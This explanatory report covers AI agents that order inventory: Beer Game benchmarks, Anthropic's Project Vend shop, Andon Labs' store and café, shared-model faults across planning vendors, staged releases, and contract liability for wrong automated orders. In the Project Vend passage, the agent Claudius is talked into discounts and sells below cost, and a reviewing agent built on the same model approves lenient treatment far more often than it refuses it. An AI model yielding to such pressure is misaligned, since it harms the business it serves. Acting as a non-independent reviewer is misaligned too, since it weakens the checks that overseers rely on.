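There is also no Beer Game test of a language model working with a formula. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* compares such combinations for a single company, and its results depend heavily on how demand behaves. The table covers simulated cases without random lead times. Higher scores are better.

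| Demand | Ordering rule alone | Language model alone | Rule with the model's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.780 |
| One step up | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.800 |
| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.791 |
| Seasonal | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.661 |

When demand stepped up once, as it does in the Beer Game, the language model alone did worse than the rule, while the two combined did slightly better than either. With steady demand, the rule alone did best. These scores come from Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than GPT-5 mini. Neither this test nor the one by Duan and colleagues involves several companies ordering from one another, so neither shows whether a formula would reduce agent bullwhip.

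### Small shops run by agents

An agent running a real shop also has to deal with suppliers, staff and customers who can argue with it. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and decided when to restock. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, stocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

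Claudius tracked its stock and reordered when items ran low. It lost money mostly through its prices. It gave away goods, let customers talk it into discounts, and bought metal cubes and sold them below cost. It had no minimum margin rule, which would have blocked those sales.

The limit on the model's order size was only a sentence in its instructions. Willison quotes it in *Project Vend*: "Do not make orders excessively larger than this," where "this" is the shop's capacity of about 30 of each product. The model had to decide what "excessively" meant each time it ordered, whereas the spending limit in the Beer Game was a fixed number that an agent couldn't exceed.

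Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models and had an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It had to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, and consult a person before every purchase. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, but it made many changes during the same period, and its employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. The better results therefore can't be credited to the newer models alone.

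Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. This agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. A company that has one agent review another's orders should therefore not count the review as an independent check.

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses. According to Fortune (2026), each has a lead agent that oversees others handling purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. Candles were one of the products, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many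 Candles* (2026). By September the shop was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, placed the orders. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

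Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that past orders no longer fitted in Mona's context window, the amount of text the model can process at one time. A planning platform has a simple safeguard against this because its inventory position includes stock on order. It can prevent orders for unusable products, such as the eggs, only if someone has recorded which products the café can use.

The café's finances are weaker evidence than its ordering mistakes, because plenty of new cafés lose money under human managers and there was no similar human-run café for comparison. By mid-May it had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. In November it still wasn't profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the model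 cost at least as much as the café took in. The evidence from ordering mistakes is selective, however, since journalists naturally report an order for 120 eggs and not the orders that were right.

### What carries over to planning platforms

All the models in the Beer Game study are now old, and current ones would probably achieve lower average costs. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 70%, and moving from Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick reduced them by 82%. Consistency didn't improve in the same way. In the 20-week game, GPT-4o mini had the smallest relative spread, at 13% of its average, because it did badly every time. The much better Llama 4 Maverick had a spread of 46%. Buyers therefore have no good reason to assume that a stronger model will be more consistent.

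Most commercial platforms calculate quantities with dedicated software, which removes the most direct source of agent bullwhip. A language model can still cause it by giving that software different inputs from one run to the next. Suppose the sauce supplier writes that deliveries will take "about a week, perhaps slightly more". If the agent enters 7 days in one run and 8 in another, the target changes from 893 cases to 999, and the order differs by 106 cases for the same email and stock. The random error in Long and colleagues' simplified model is also an error in the target, so their argument applies even when the software calculates correctly.

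Before launch, a company can check how much an agent's orders vary between runs by replaying the same month of emails, sales and deliveries many times. An ordinary trial alongside human planners would not reveal this variation because it runs each day only once. Thirty replays would be enough to measure a spread as large as those in the Beer Game, but they would have about a 74% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, so the company would still need to limit what an agent can spend.

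The game also leaves out much of a real supply chain. It has one product, no second supplier, no shared trucks and no promotions, and each supplier has only one customer. The single-customer setup probably exaggerates the danger to suppliers. If a sauce maker serves ten chains of equal size whose agents make unrelated errors, the errors partly cancel, and its total orders vary about a third as much, relative to their size, as a single chain's orders. The errors don't cancel when the agents all make the same one at the same time.

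## When many companies depend on the same faulty model

A sauce maker that supplies ten chains equally ships about 1,000 cases on an ordinary day, 100 to each. If one chain's agent sets the lead time 20% too high, that chain orders 248 cases and the sauce maker's total rises by 15%. A clerk can see that the order is out of line with the other nine and may call to ask why. If all ten agents make the same mistake on the same night, the total rises by 148%. No customer stands out, and the orders look like a real jump in demand.

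A shared fault is a single defect that reaches many customers because they use the same model or release. The part of the agent that contains the defect determines how far it spreads and who can stop it.

### The layers that customers share

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast a change reaches customers | What can differ between customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The AI developer that trains or hosts it | Immediately if the developer hosts it | The model or version, if the vendor offers a choice |
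| Vendor-trained model | The planning vendor | With the vendor's next update | Extra training on a customer's own decisions |
| Agent instructions and tools | The vendor, or a customer that builds its own agents | Within minutes if the vendor hosts the agent | Limits, documents and connections that the customer adds |
| Software release | The vendor, though some customers can choose the date | Days to months | Settings, installed modules and release date |
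| Outside data feed | The company that supplies the data | Minutes to a day | Whether a customer subscribes, and what it checks |

The base model is the general language model, such as Claude or GPT, on which a vendor builds its agents. The model's developer usually hosts it, and the vendor's software sends it requests over the internet, so the developer can change the servers or settings around the model without changing its name. Some models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. A vendor that runs its own copy of an open-weight model keeps the same model until the vendor decides to replace it.

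Instructions are the easiest layer to change. A vendor could add a sentence to its agent's instructions in the afternoon and affect that night's orders at every customer. A new software release normally goes through more testing, and a cautious customer may be able to postpone it.

Planning platforms from different vendors can use the same outside data feeds. If a shipping data company wrongly reported that a port had closed, agents from SAP, Kinaxis and Blue Yonder might all send containers elsewhere, even if each ran on a different model.

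### The base models behind the platforms

SAP's dependence on an outside developer is well documented, but sources differ on its extent. In May 2026 the company announced plans to build Claude, Anthropic's model, into its products. Forrester describes Claude as SAP's primary reasoning model. SAP (2026) calls it "a primary reasoning and agentic capability", and a separate SAP announcement lists it "among the foundation models" for agents in areas such as procurement and supply chains. If Forrester's description is right, a fault in Claude could affect most customers that use SAP's agents, but SAP's wording is also consistent with a much smaller share.

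SAP expects Claude to help agents act for hundreds of thousands of customers, including by rerouting supplier orders mid-shipment. According to SAPinsider (2026), SAP's assistant, Joule, will add business context to a request and pass it to Claude when the task needs an agent. SAP also has its own model for tables of business data, and offers models from Mistral and Cohere to customers that need local control over their data. Forrester noted in May that most of SAP's 224 agents and 51 assistants were a mixture of finished products, early versions and previews. Tredger (2026) reports in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* that the underlying platform was generally available by October.

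Customers that build their own agents with SAP's Joule Studio have more choice. EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026) reports that the studio offers more than 70 models, partly so that customers can avoid relying too heavily on one provider. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told Computer Weekly (*Sapphire 2026*, 2026) that customers can build with any language model they want.

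Offering many models reduces shared dependence on one model only if customers choose different ones, and many people keep the default setting. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes faults in its programming agent in spring 2026, gives an example. The company had lowered the agent's default reasoning level, and users complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices showing how to raise the level, but most users kept the default.

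Forrester warns that SAP's reliance on Claude creates "concentration risk", which it expects to become a matter for company boards in regulated industries within 24 months. Its concern is mainly commercial. SAP's plans depend on a stable partnership with Anthropic, and 21% of the business software buyers in Forrester's research named vendor lock-in as a top commercial concern. A contract with a second model developer doesn't protect a company from a shared fault until someone notices that the current model is making mistakes.

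Forrester also expects two main alliances to form, Microsoft with OpenAI and SAP with Anthropic, while Oracle and some other vendors stay neutral. Through such alliances, companies that think they are independent can come to depend on the same model. Kinaxis says it designed its Agent Studio to work with models that include OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A supermarket chain using GPT through Kinaxis and a sauce maker using it through Microsoft would have different planning vendors but the same base model. Kinaxis doesn't specify in its announcement whether the customer chooses the model or whether the model version stays fixed.

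### Blue Yonder's Model Training Factory

Blue Yonder wants to depend less on outside developers. In 2026 it announced the Model Training Factory, a system for specializing NVIDIA's open-weight models for supply chain tasks. Duncan Angove, then Blue Yonder's chief executive, called the aim "owned intelligence, not rented intelligence". He argued that companies could lose control of a competitive asset if they rely too heavily on outside AI providers to use their operational knowledge (Mills, 2026, *Newsweek webinar*).

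The factory starts with a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Blue Yonder trains it further on examples of a particular task, tests it on multi-step workflows, grades the results and retrains it under supervision. According to Blue Yonder, a model must meet strict evaluation criteria before customers can use it. Small models would make frequent warehouse decisions, while larger ones would handle complicated planning.

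The first tasks are all in the warehouse. They include allocation shortages, where there isn't enough stock to fill every order as planned, and decisions about goods still in trailers in the yard. Software has to make such decisions quickly and many times a day, so the cost of each one matters. In *Blue Yonder pushes supply chain AI toward autonomous operations* (2026), a sponsored SiliconANGLE interview, Blue Yonder's Chris Burchett said a small trained model would be "faster, better, cheaper" for this repetitive work. He also said Nemotron had performed about as well in tests as other models of its size, so Blue Yonder doesn't seem to have chosen it for superior accuracy.

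SiliconANGLE's *Blue Yonder redesigns supply chain operations around AI agents* (2026) reports that Blue Yonder sends work to larger models only where the benefit justifies the cost. A Blue Yonder agent could therefore depend on both NVIDIA's model and another developer's.

Blue Yonder trains its models on artificial examples, called synthetic data, rather than customers' records. This protects confidential information, but the models then depend heavily on the quality of the examples. Suppose the examples never include a delivery split into two halves. A model might treat the first half as a shortage and take sauce away from some shops, even though the rest is due an hour later. Every customer would receive a model with the same gap in its training. The tests might omit split deliveries too if the same team wrote them.

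It is unclear how Blue Yonder makes its synthetic examples. In the same announcement, an NVIDIA executive says that the factory trains models with "proprietary supply chain data", and Angove refers to telemetry, the records that software keeps of its own operation. These statements could all be true if Blue Yonder generates the synthetic examples from its own knowledge and software. A customer would still want to know which real situations the examples represent.

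Burchett also said that customers never share a running copy of a model. This stops one company's data from reaching another, but the companies can still make the same mistake. If 1,000 retailers each have a private copy of the same trained model, every copy has the same gaps. NVIDIA instead trained a Nemotron model for its own supply chain, using its planners' decisions about scarce parts. Some of that model's faults will be unique to NVIDIA, but it could share others with any model built on Nemotron.

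There was no public sign by mid-November 2026 that the factory's models had reached customers. Blue Yonder had expected the first ones to enter customer production later in the year. In August, *Blue Yonder unveils AI tools & sustainability findings* (Lagonsin, 2026) still described them in the future tense, and on 16 November Mills wrote that Blue Yonder "is developing" them. The company named its technology chief, Salil Joshi, as interim chief executive that month (*Blue Yonder kündigt Führungswechsel an*, 2026), so its timetable may change.

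If the models succeed, control will move from the AI developer to the planning vendor. NVIDIA couldn't change Blue Yonder's copy of Nemotron overnight, but Blue Yonder could send a faulty version to many of its more than 3,000 customers.

### An outage, a loss of quality and a wrong action

| Fault | What a planner sees | What remains after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The agent doesn't answer | A backlog of work |
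| Silent loss of quality | Ordinary-looking answers, more of them wrong | Scattered mistakes that someone has to find |
| Confident wrong action | A completed order with a plausible explanation | Unneeded goods, missing goods or misrouted freight |

The best-known recent outage from a shared update began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its software on customers' Windows computers. The software runs deep inside the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

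Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run an older version of its software, but they still received the faulty file because that choice applied only to software releases, not to configuration files. A planning vendor could repeat this mistake by letting customers postpone its quarterly release while changing the agents' instructions for everyone at once.

An agent outage would usually do less damage than the CrowdStrike file. If the language model stopped answering, the order-up-to rule could keep ordering sauce as long as it ran separately, though nobody would read the supplier's email about glass jars. A wrong order is harder to detect than a crashed computer, which is obvious within minutes, because the agent keeps working after sending it. It is also harder to undo. A repaired computer works as before, but correcting the agent doesn't remove the sauce from the warehouse.

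Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 were closer to a silent loss of quality. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a copy of the company's account, Anthropic attributes them to three infrastructure bugs and denies ever lowering quality to cope with demand. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained strange characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic took too long to notice the problems.

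The faults didn't affect everyone equally. In the worst hour, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025). On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, which made the cause harder to find. On 12 September the company was still adding an older model to the affected list, and it closed the incident five days later, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

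An agent is more exposed to this kind of fault than someone who asks a single question. It might call the model five times to respond to the sauce supplier's email. If each call had an independent 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, about 58% of such tasks would include at least one affected call. The share of tasks with errors could be lower, because an affected call can still return a correct answer.

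There are two reasons to be careful with this precedent. Many of Claude's users in 2025 read its answers and complained, but a planning agent can send an order that nobody reads. The loss of quality also produced varied symptoms, and if planning agents' mistakes varied as much, they would partly cancel out at a supplier with many customers.

In spring 2026, Anthropic described a fault in agents themselves. Three changes had degraded its programming agent, Claude Code, as well as Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit other companies can use to build agents.

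From 4 March to 7 April, Anthropic set Claude Code's default level of reasoning lower to make it respond faster. A change on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning from a session once, after an hour without activity. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step, so the agent continued without the record of why it had taken earlier actions, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, among other limits. This reduced the quality of the agent's code, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

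The same kind of memory bug in a planning agent could be expensive. An agent that had arranged a transfer of sauce and then lost its reasoning might buy the same quantity from a second supplier.

Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. The word limit had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one test. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like random variation. Customers still noticed, and Fortune (2026) reports cancelled subscriptions and quotes an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

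The three changes did not affect companies that sent requests directly to the model through Anthropic's API. A planning vendor that used Claude this way, with its own instructions, would have avoided them, while one that had built its agents with the SDK might not have. Knowing that two products both use Claude is therefore not enough to tell whether a fault will affect both.

This fault was in a programming agent and led to bad code, not bad purchase orders. Planning vendors' announcements and manuals don't describe a comparable fault in their own agents, but vendors would be unlikely to report one there.

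An equally small fault could cause a confident wrong action. Suppose an update makes a model read dates in the American order. On 1 December, a European supplier confirms delivery on "03/12", meaning 3 December. The agent reads it as 12 March, cancels the order and buys sauce elsewhere. The reason it records looks sensible, because a delay of more than three months would justify the switch. If 1,000 chains use the same agent, many will cancel good orders and turn to the same few alternative suppliers on the same night.

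### Ten customers on average, or a thousand at once

Suppose each of 1,000 customers has a 1% chance per year of a serious agent fault. On average, the fault hits ten customers a year, whether the faults are independent or shared. The difference is in how much the number varies:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

N is the number of customers, p is each customer's yearly risk, and ρ is the correlation between faults at any two customers. When ρ is 0, faults at different customers are unrelated, and when it is 1, a fault hits every customer or none.

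| Correlation | Average number hit per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

If faults are independent, they hit between 4 and 16 customers in nearly every year. If all customers share one fault, it hits none of them in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 in the other year. Real cases will usually fall in between, as Claude's did in 2025. But a correlation of only 0.01, which would be very hard to detect by looking at individual customers, already more than triples the standard deviation of the number hit each year.

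A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a shared model is safe. If each customer had a 1% risk of a fault each year and faults were independent, the chance of a year with no faults at any customer would be about 1 in 23,000, so the vendor would soon learn how common they were. If instead every fault hit all customers at once, the vendor would have a 90% chance of going ten years in a row without a fault, at the same 1% yearly risk to each customer.

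Costs can also differ even when the averages are equal. Carriers can probably find enough trucks when ten chains need emergency deliveries, but when 1,000 chains need them in the same week, prices rise and some chains get no truck. Suppose each affected customer loses $100,000, plus $100 for every customer hit by the fault that year. Each then loses $101,000 if ten customers are hit, and $200,000 if all 1,000 are.

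On these invented figures, independent faults cost all customers together about $1.01 million a year on average. A fully shared fault costs them $2 million, although it hits the same number of customers on average. These totals leave out the suppliers, which would then pass inflated orders further up the chain.

### Why one shared model may still be better

The comparison so far assumes the same 1% risk for both arrangements, but a well-tested shared model should be less likely to fail. A vendor with 1,000 customers can spend far more on testing than a retailer that builds its own agent. Suppose a model misreads one supplier email in 10,000. A retailer that tests it on 1,000 emails has less than a 10% chance of seeing the mistake, while a vendor that tests it on 100,000 will almost certainly see it.

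With the costs used above, the shared model is cheaper on average than the independent models if testing reduces its yearly risk below about 0.5%, roughly half of theirs. At a risk of 0.2%, its average yearly cost falls to $400,000, less than half that of the independent models.

A shared fault also needs only one repair. When Anthropic found the bug that erased its agent's reasoning, one fix was enough for every customer that installed it. Ten retailers with ten different faults would each have to investigate separately, and some might never notice that anything was wrong. A popular product also benefits from its users' reports. Anthropic says it was able to identify and fix the problems because people posted specific, reproducible examples.

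Blue Yonder's *Announcements, partnerships and customer success* (2026) makes a related argument for specialised models. In it, Angove calls general models such as Claude and Gemini "incredibly powerful" but describes supply chains as an environment of hard limits and physical consequences. A small model that handles only warehouse shortages is easier to test thoroughly than one that can do almost anything. That is a reason to expect better results from specialised models, but Blue Yonder hasn't yet published error rates that would show whether its own are safer.

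Tests find the faults that testers thought to look for and some others by chance, so more testing doesn't necessarily find the rest. Anthropic's usual tests missed the harm from the word limit, and a planning vendor might replay 100,000 old emails and still miss the date error if all the emails came from American suppliers.

A single retailer would probably do better with the well-tested model, because that lowers its own risk. A shared fault is more dangerous to suppliers and carriers, which did not choose the model and would receive mistaken orders from many retailers at once. They would benefit most from controls that stop a fault before it reaches every retailer that uses the model.

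### Local settings, staged releases, fixed versions and second models

Customers that use the same agent can be affected differently by the same fault because their local settings differ, including their caps on order size. If a fault multiplied every order for sauce by ten and 700 of 1,000 customers had a suitable cap, only the other 300 would send the inflated orders to suppliers. Caps don't help against a 20% error in the lead time, because the resulting orders stay under every customer's cap. Caps also vary less than they seem to if most customers keep the vendor's default limits.

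SAP's planned "company memory" could be another source of variety. According to Forrester, it would store a customer's policies and approval chains and learn from each exception and override. Two companies using the same base model could then get different behaviour from their agents. This might prevent some shared faults, for example if one company's memory recorded that a supplier always writes dates with the day before the month. Forrester found no public examples of company memory in live use when SAP announced it.

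In a staged release, a vendor gives a new version to a few customers, watches the results and then extends it to more. How much this helps depends on how long each stage lasts. If a fault takes 21 days to notice and the vendor plans to move from 10 customers to 100 and then to 1,000, the first stage has to last at least 21 days for the vendor to catch the fault while only 10 customers have the new version.

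| Release plan | Customer-days with the fault |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 21,000 |
| A new stage every 7 days | 7,770 |
| A new stage every 21 days | 210 |

With weekly stages, the fault reaches all 1,000 customers a week before anyone notices it. This is a danger in replenishment because the first unneeded sauce doesn't arrive for seven days, and a planner may take even longer to connect it with the update. For any change that might make its agents less capable, Anthropic now plans gradual releases and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before the company releases it more widely. A planning vendor would need longer soak periods than a maker of programming tools, since programmers can often test an agent's work the same day.

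A slow release can miss a fault that only a rare event triggers. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation of a cloud outage in June 2025. Google had introduced new code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during the release because only a particular policy change would activate it. Google had also not put the code behind a switch for turning the feature on gradually. Similarly, a planning vendor could release an update carefully in August and discover in December that it mishandles Christmas promotions.

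Slow releases are a problem when a change is urgent. CrowdStrike sent its configuration files quickly because attackers move quickly. A planning vendor that has found the date error shouldn't wait 42 days to correct it for everyone, but an emergency fix that skips the stages can introduce a new shared fault. As a compromise, the vendor could switch off the affected function everywhere immediately and then release the repaired version in stages.

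A fixed model version lets a company test the model with its own emails and keep using that version without unannounced changes to the model. But it would not have prevented either of Anthropic's two episodes. The 2025 bugs were in the servers and software that ran the models, and the 2026 changes were to the agent's settings, memory and instructions. A vendor that promises a fixed version should therefore specify whether the promise also covers those parts of the system.

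Staying on one model version also only postpones some changes. Developers eventually retire old models, and customers still using them may then have to switch at about the same time. An open-weight model such as Nemotron avoids this deadline because the planning vendor can keep running its own copy, but that copy would keep any faults that NVIDIA had corrected in later versions.

A second model can take over during an outage or check the main model's work. If two models were each unavailable 1% of the time, and their outages were independent, both would be down 0.01% of the time. But if 0.2 percentage points of each model's 1% came from a cloud service that both used, they would fail together about 0.2% of the time, roughly 20 times as often.

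It is harder for a second model to check the first than to take over from it, because the two may agree on a wrong answer. A reviewer based on the same model is a poor safeguard, as Anthropic found when it put a second agent in charge of its office shop. A different model offers more independence. When Anthropic gave two of its models the code containing the memory bug and all the related code to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. But if two models read "03/12" with the same instructions and no other information, they could easily make the same mistake. It would be safer for the software to compare the date with the one on the original purchase order and send any delay of more than a month to a planner.

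A vendor can also keep some customers on the previous version for comparison. Suppose an update makes every order 5% too large, and a typical chain's weekly purchases vary by 10% relative to its sales. No single chain could distinguish the error from ordinary weekly variation. If the vendor left 50 of its 1,000 customers on the old version, the average difference between the groups would normally vary by only about 1.5%, so a 5% gap would stand out after the first week. The vendor would need permission to combine its customers' weekly totals, but wouldn't need to see individual orders.

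## Who is bound by an agent's wrong order and who pays for it

Suppose the supermarket chain's agent orders 2,930 cases of sauce at $20 each when the chain needs 293. The supplier expects $58,600, but the chain wants to pay only $5,860. The chain may try to refuse the extra cases and, if it can't, to recover their cost from the company that sold it the software, but it will often fail at both.

### When the order binds the buyer

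A purchase order is normally an offer, which the buyer can withdraw until the supplier accepts it by confirming or shipping. If the supplier's software confirms orders within seconds, the buyer can no longer withdraw the order by the time a planner hears of it.

The chain can be bound by the order even though nobody approved it. In the United States, the main law here is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute for states to adopt. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it, and the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code also apply to such transactions. Under section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* reproduces, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

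The Act's term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person's review, so it includes both the order-up-to rule and a language model. The drafters' commentary gives the example of a computer that issues a purchase order when stock data meet preset conditions, and treats the order as the act of the company that uses the computer. The intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine.

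The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached much the same position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template adopted in 2024 that binds nobody until a country enacts it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated action, even one with an unexpected result, to whoever the parties have agreed on or, if they haven't agreed, to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

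Even if the planning vendor hosts the agent and controls its instructions, the chain would almost certainly be the user. The factors in the guide are who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. The guide does not settle whether the chain has a claim against the vendor, which is separate from what the chain owes the supplier.

### What the supplier should have noticed

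Both laws provide some relief for mistakes. Section 10 of the American Act lets individuals cancel when they make an error while dealing with a company's software, for example by typing the wrong quantity into a web shop. A company whose own agent made the error doesn't have that right and has to rely on an agreed checking procedure or the general law of mistake.

The checking procedure is the more dependable of the two. Suppose the chain and its supplier agree that any order above three times the usual size needs a second confirmation. If the chain's system follows the procedure but the supplier's software skips it and ships 2,930 cases, the chain can avoid the order, as long as the check would have revealed the error. The chain has no such right if its own system skipped the check.

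Without an agreed procedure, American law usually lets a company out of a contract over a mistake that only it made only if the mistake was serious, the company didn't bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Similarly, under Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can choose to leave out, the supplier can't rely on the order if the chain couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the chain didn't expect it.

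An order ten times the usual size might meet the second condition, unless the chain often runs large promotions. An order for 441 cases, the result of a lead time 20% too long, would not meet it because the supplier has no reason to question the order, so the chain has to pay. The law of mistake therefore helps most with errors that a simple cap on order size would have stopped.

The chain may also struggle to meet the first condition of article 8, because vendors warn their customers in writing that AI output can be wrong. A supplier could argue that a company that accepted this warning should have expected an occasional absurd order. The chain could reply that it expected some errors but not this one. The guide calls for an objective judgement in light of all the circumstances, so the outcome is hard to predict.

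It is also unclear what a supplier "knows" when its own software accepts the order and nobody reads it. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would determine a company's state of mind from how its system was designed and deployed, but decided to leave the question to judges. The words "could reasonably be expected to have known" at least make it harder for a supplier to benefit from not reading orders.

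A fault shared by several chains weakens each chain's position further, because inflated orders from ten chains on the same night look like real demand. A sauce maker could reasonably conclude that one of its competitors had failed, and buy enough tomatoes to fill the orders.

Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing their own rules for automated orders. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses for this purpose, but the May 2026 text was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

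### What the software contracts promise

Once the chain has to pay the supplier, it will look at its contract with the software vendor. SAP's *Master Cloud Customer Agreement* (2025), a sample contract for American customers, states that the customer "will assess Output", including by human review, before relying on it for any purpose. This requirement fits badly with autonomous ordering. SAP also warns that its AI may produce incorrect or nonsensical results. The assessment clause also appears in SAP (2024), so it predates the "Autonomous" product range SAP announced in May 2026.

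SAP's products are now marketed differently. GBM's *Autonomous Enterprise* (2026), a slide deck about them, describes agents that "handle routine transactions end to end". SAP's *Key terms* defines the autonomous enterprise more mildly, with "less manual coordination", but even that suggests people will check less.

A chain that uses SAP's agents the way the marketing suggests may break its contract. SAP's warranties don't apply if the customer uses the service in a way that the agreement or documentation doesn't allow. On a strict reading, the chain loses its warranty if it lets an agent send orders that nobody has assessed. A court might accept order caps and random checks as assessment, since the clause on assessment doesn't require a person to look at every order. A cautious buyer would ask SAP to settle this in writing before switching approval off.

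SAP's policy on connections to its software (SAP, 2026) prohibits AI systems that plan and carry out sequences of calls from using those connections, except through routes SAP has endorsed. The policy is part of SAP's documentation, so a chain that connected another company's agent by an unapproved route could also lose its warranty.

Oracle's terms for AI features put even more of the risk on the customer (Oracle, 2025). The customer is "solely responsible" for using the output and must independently verify it first. Oracle supplies the output "as is" and disclaims all liability for it, as far as the law allows. The customer must also defend Oracle against third-party claims arising from the output. If the sauce supplier sued Oracle over the mistaken order, the chain would have to pay for Oracle's defence and any damages.

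The main contracts are more alike. The table uses SAP's sample contract and Oracle (2023), the online agreement from Oracle's Bahamas company. Oracle's contracts for other countries may differ.

| Term | SAP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor warrants | The service materially matches its documentation, with the skill of an experienced supplier | The service materially matches its specifications, with reasonable care and skill |
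| Remedy if it doesn't | Correction, or termination with a refund of unused fees | The same |
| Losses the vendor won't pay | Indirect and consequential losses, lost profits | The same, plus lost revenue and sales |
| Most the vendor will pay | A year's fees for the affected service | What the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months |
| AI output | Customer must assess it; SAP's protection against third-party claims doesn't cover it | Supplied "as is", all liability disclaimed |

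SAP's contract caps liability for a bad purchase order, though it leaves some other liabilities uncapped, such as those for certain intellectual property claims. The customer also has only one year to sue from when it knew, or should have known, the facts. That is short for a fault that raises orders by a few per cent and goes unnoticed for months.

A large retailer can negotiate these standard terms. In SAP's contract, the order form takes precedence over everything else, so a higher cap written there would replace the standard one.

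### A $5 million loss and a $600,000 cap

One mistaken order for sauce would rarely cost more than a year's software fees, but an error that affects many products easily can. Suppose a faulty release makes the agent order ten times the usual amount of 100 fresh products one night. The chain normally orders 300 cases of each at $20 a case, so it receives 270,000 unneeded cases worth $5.4 million. It sells a fifth of them before they spoil and throws away the rest, at a cost of $4.32 million. It also loses $680,000 in profit because the surplus leaves no room in its cold stores for other goods, which brings the total loss to $5 million.

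If the chain pays $600,000 a year for the service, the cap limits its claim to 12% of the loss. It would probably recover less, because the contract excludes lost profit and the vendor would argue that the spoiled food is also an indirect loss, since it arose from the chain's contracts with its suppliers. If the claim is for breach of warranty, the only remedies are a repair or, if that fails, termination. A chain that ended its subscription with three months left would get back $150,000.

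Under Oracle's AI terms the chain might recover nothing, because Oracle disclaims liability for output rather than only capping it. The chain would have to show that the fault lay in ordinary software instead, which could be difficult when a language model, an optimiser and a write connection all contributed to the same order.

Oracle's formula counts only money already paid, so a new customer can have a lower cap. Two months into a contract with monthly payments of $50,000, the cap would be $100,000, although the agent can already place as many orders as it will in its fifth year.

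Courts don't always enforce such limits. SAP's sample is governed by New York law, and New York courts generally refuse to apply a liability cap to gross negligence. To get past the cap, the chain would have to prove much more than an ordinary programming error, perhaps that the vendor knew about the fault and released the update anyway.

### When every customer claims at once

The caps apply to each customer separately, so they don't limit what a vendor could owe in total. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% yearly risk of the same $5 million loss, and each pays $600,000 a year. If the faults are independent, about ten customers claim in a typical year, and the vendor owes them $6 million even if it pays every claim up to the cap. If one fault hits all 1,000, the customers lose $5 billion, and the vendor owes up to $600 million.

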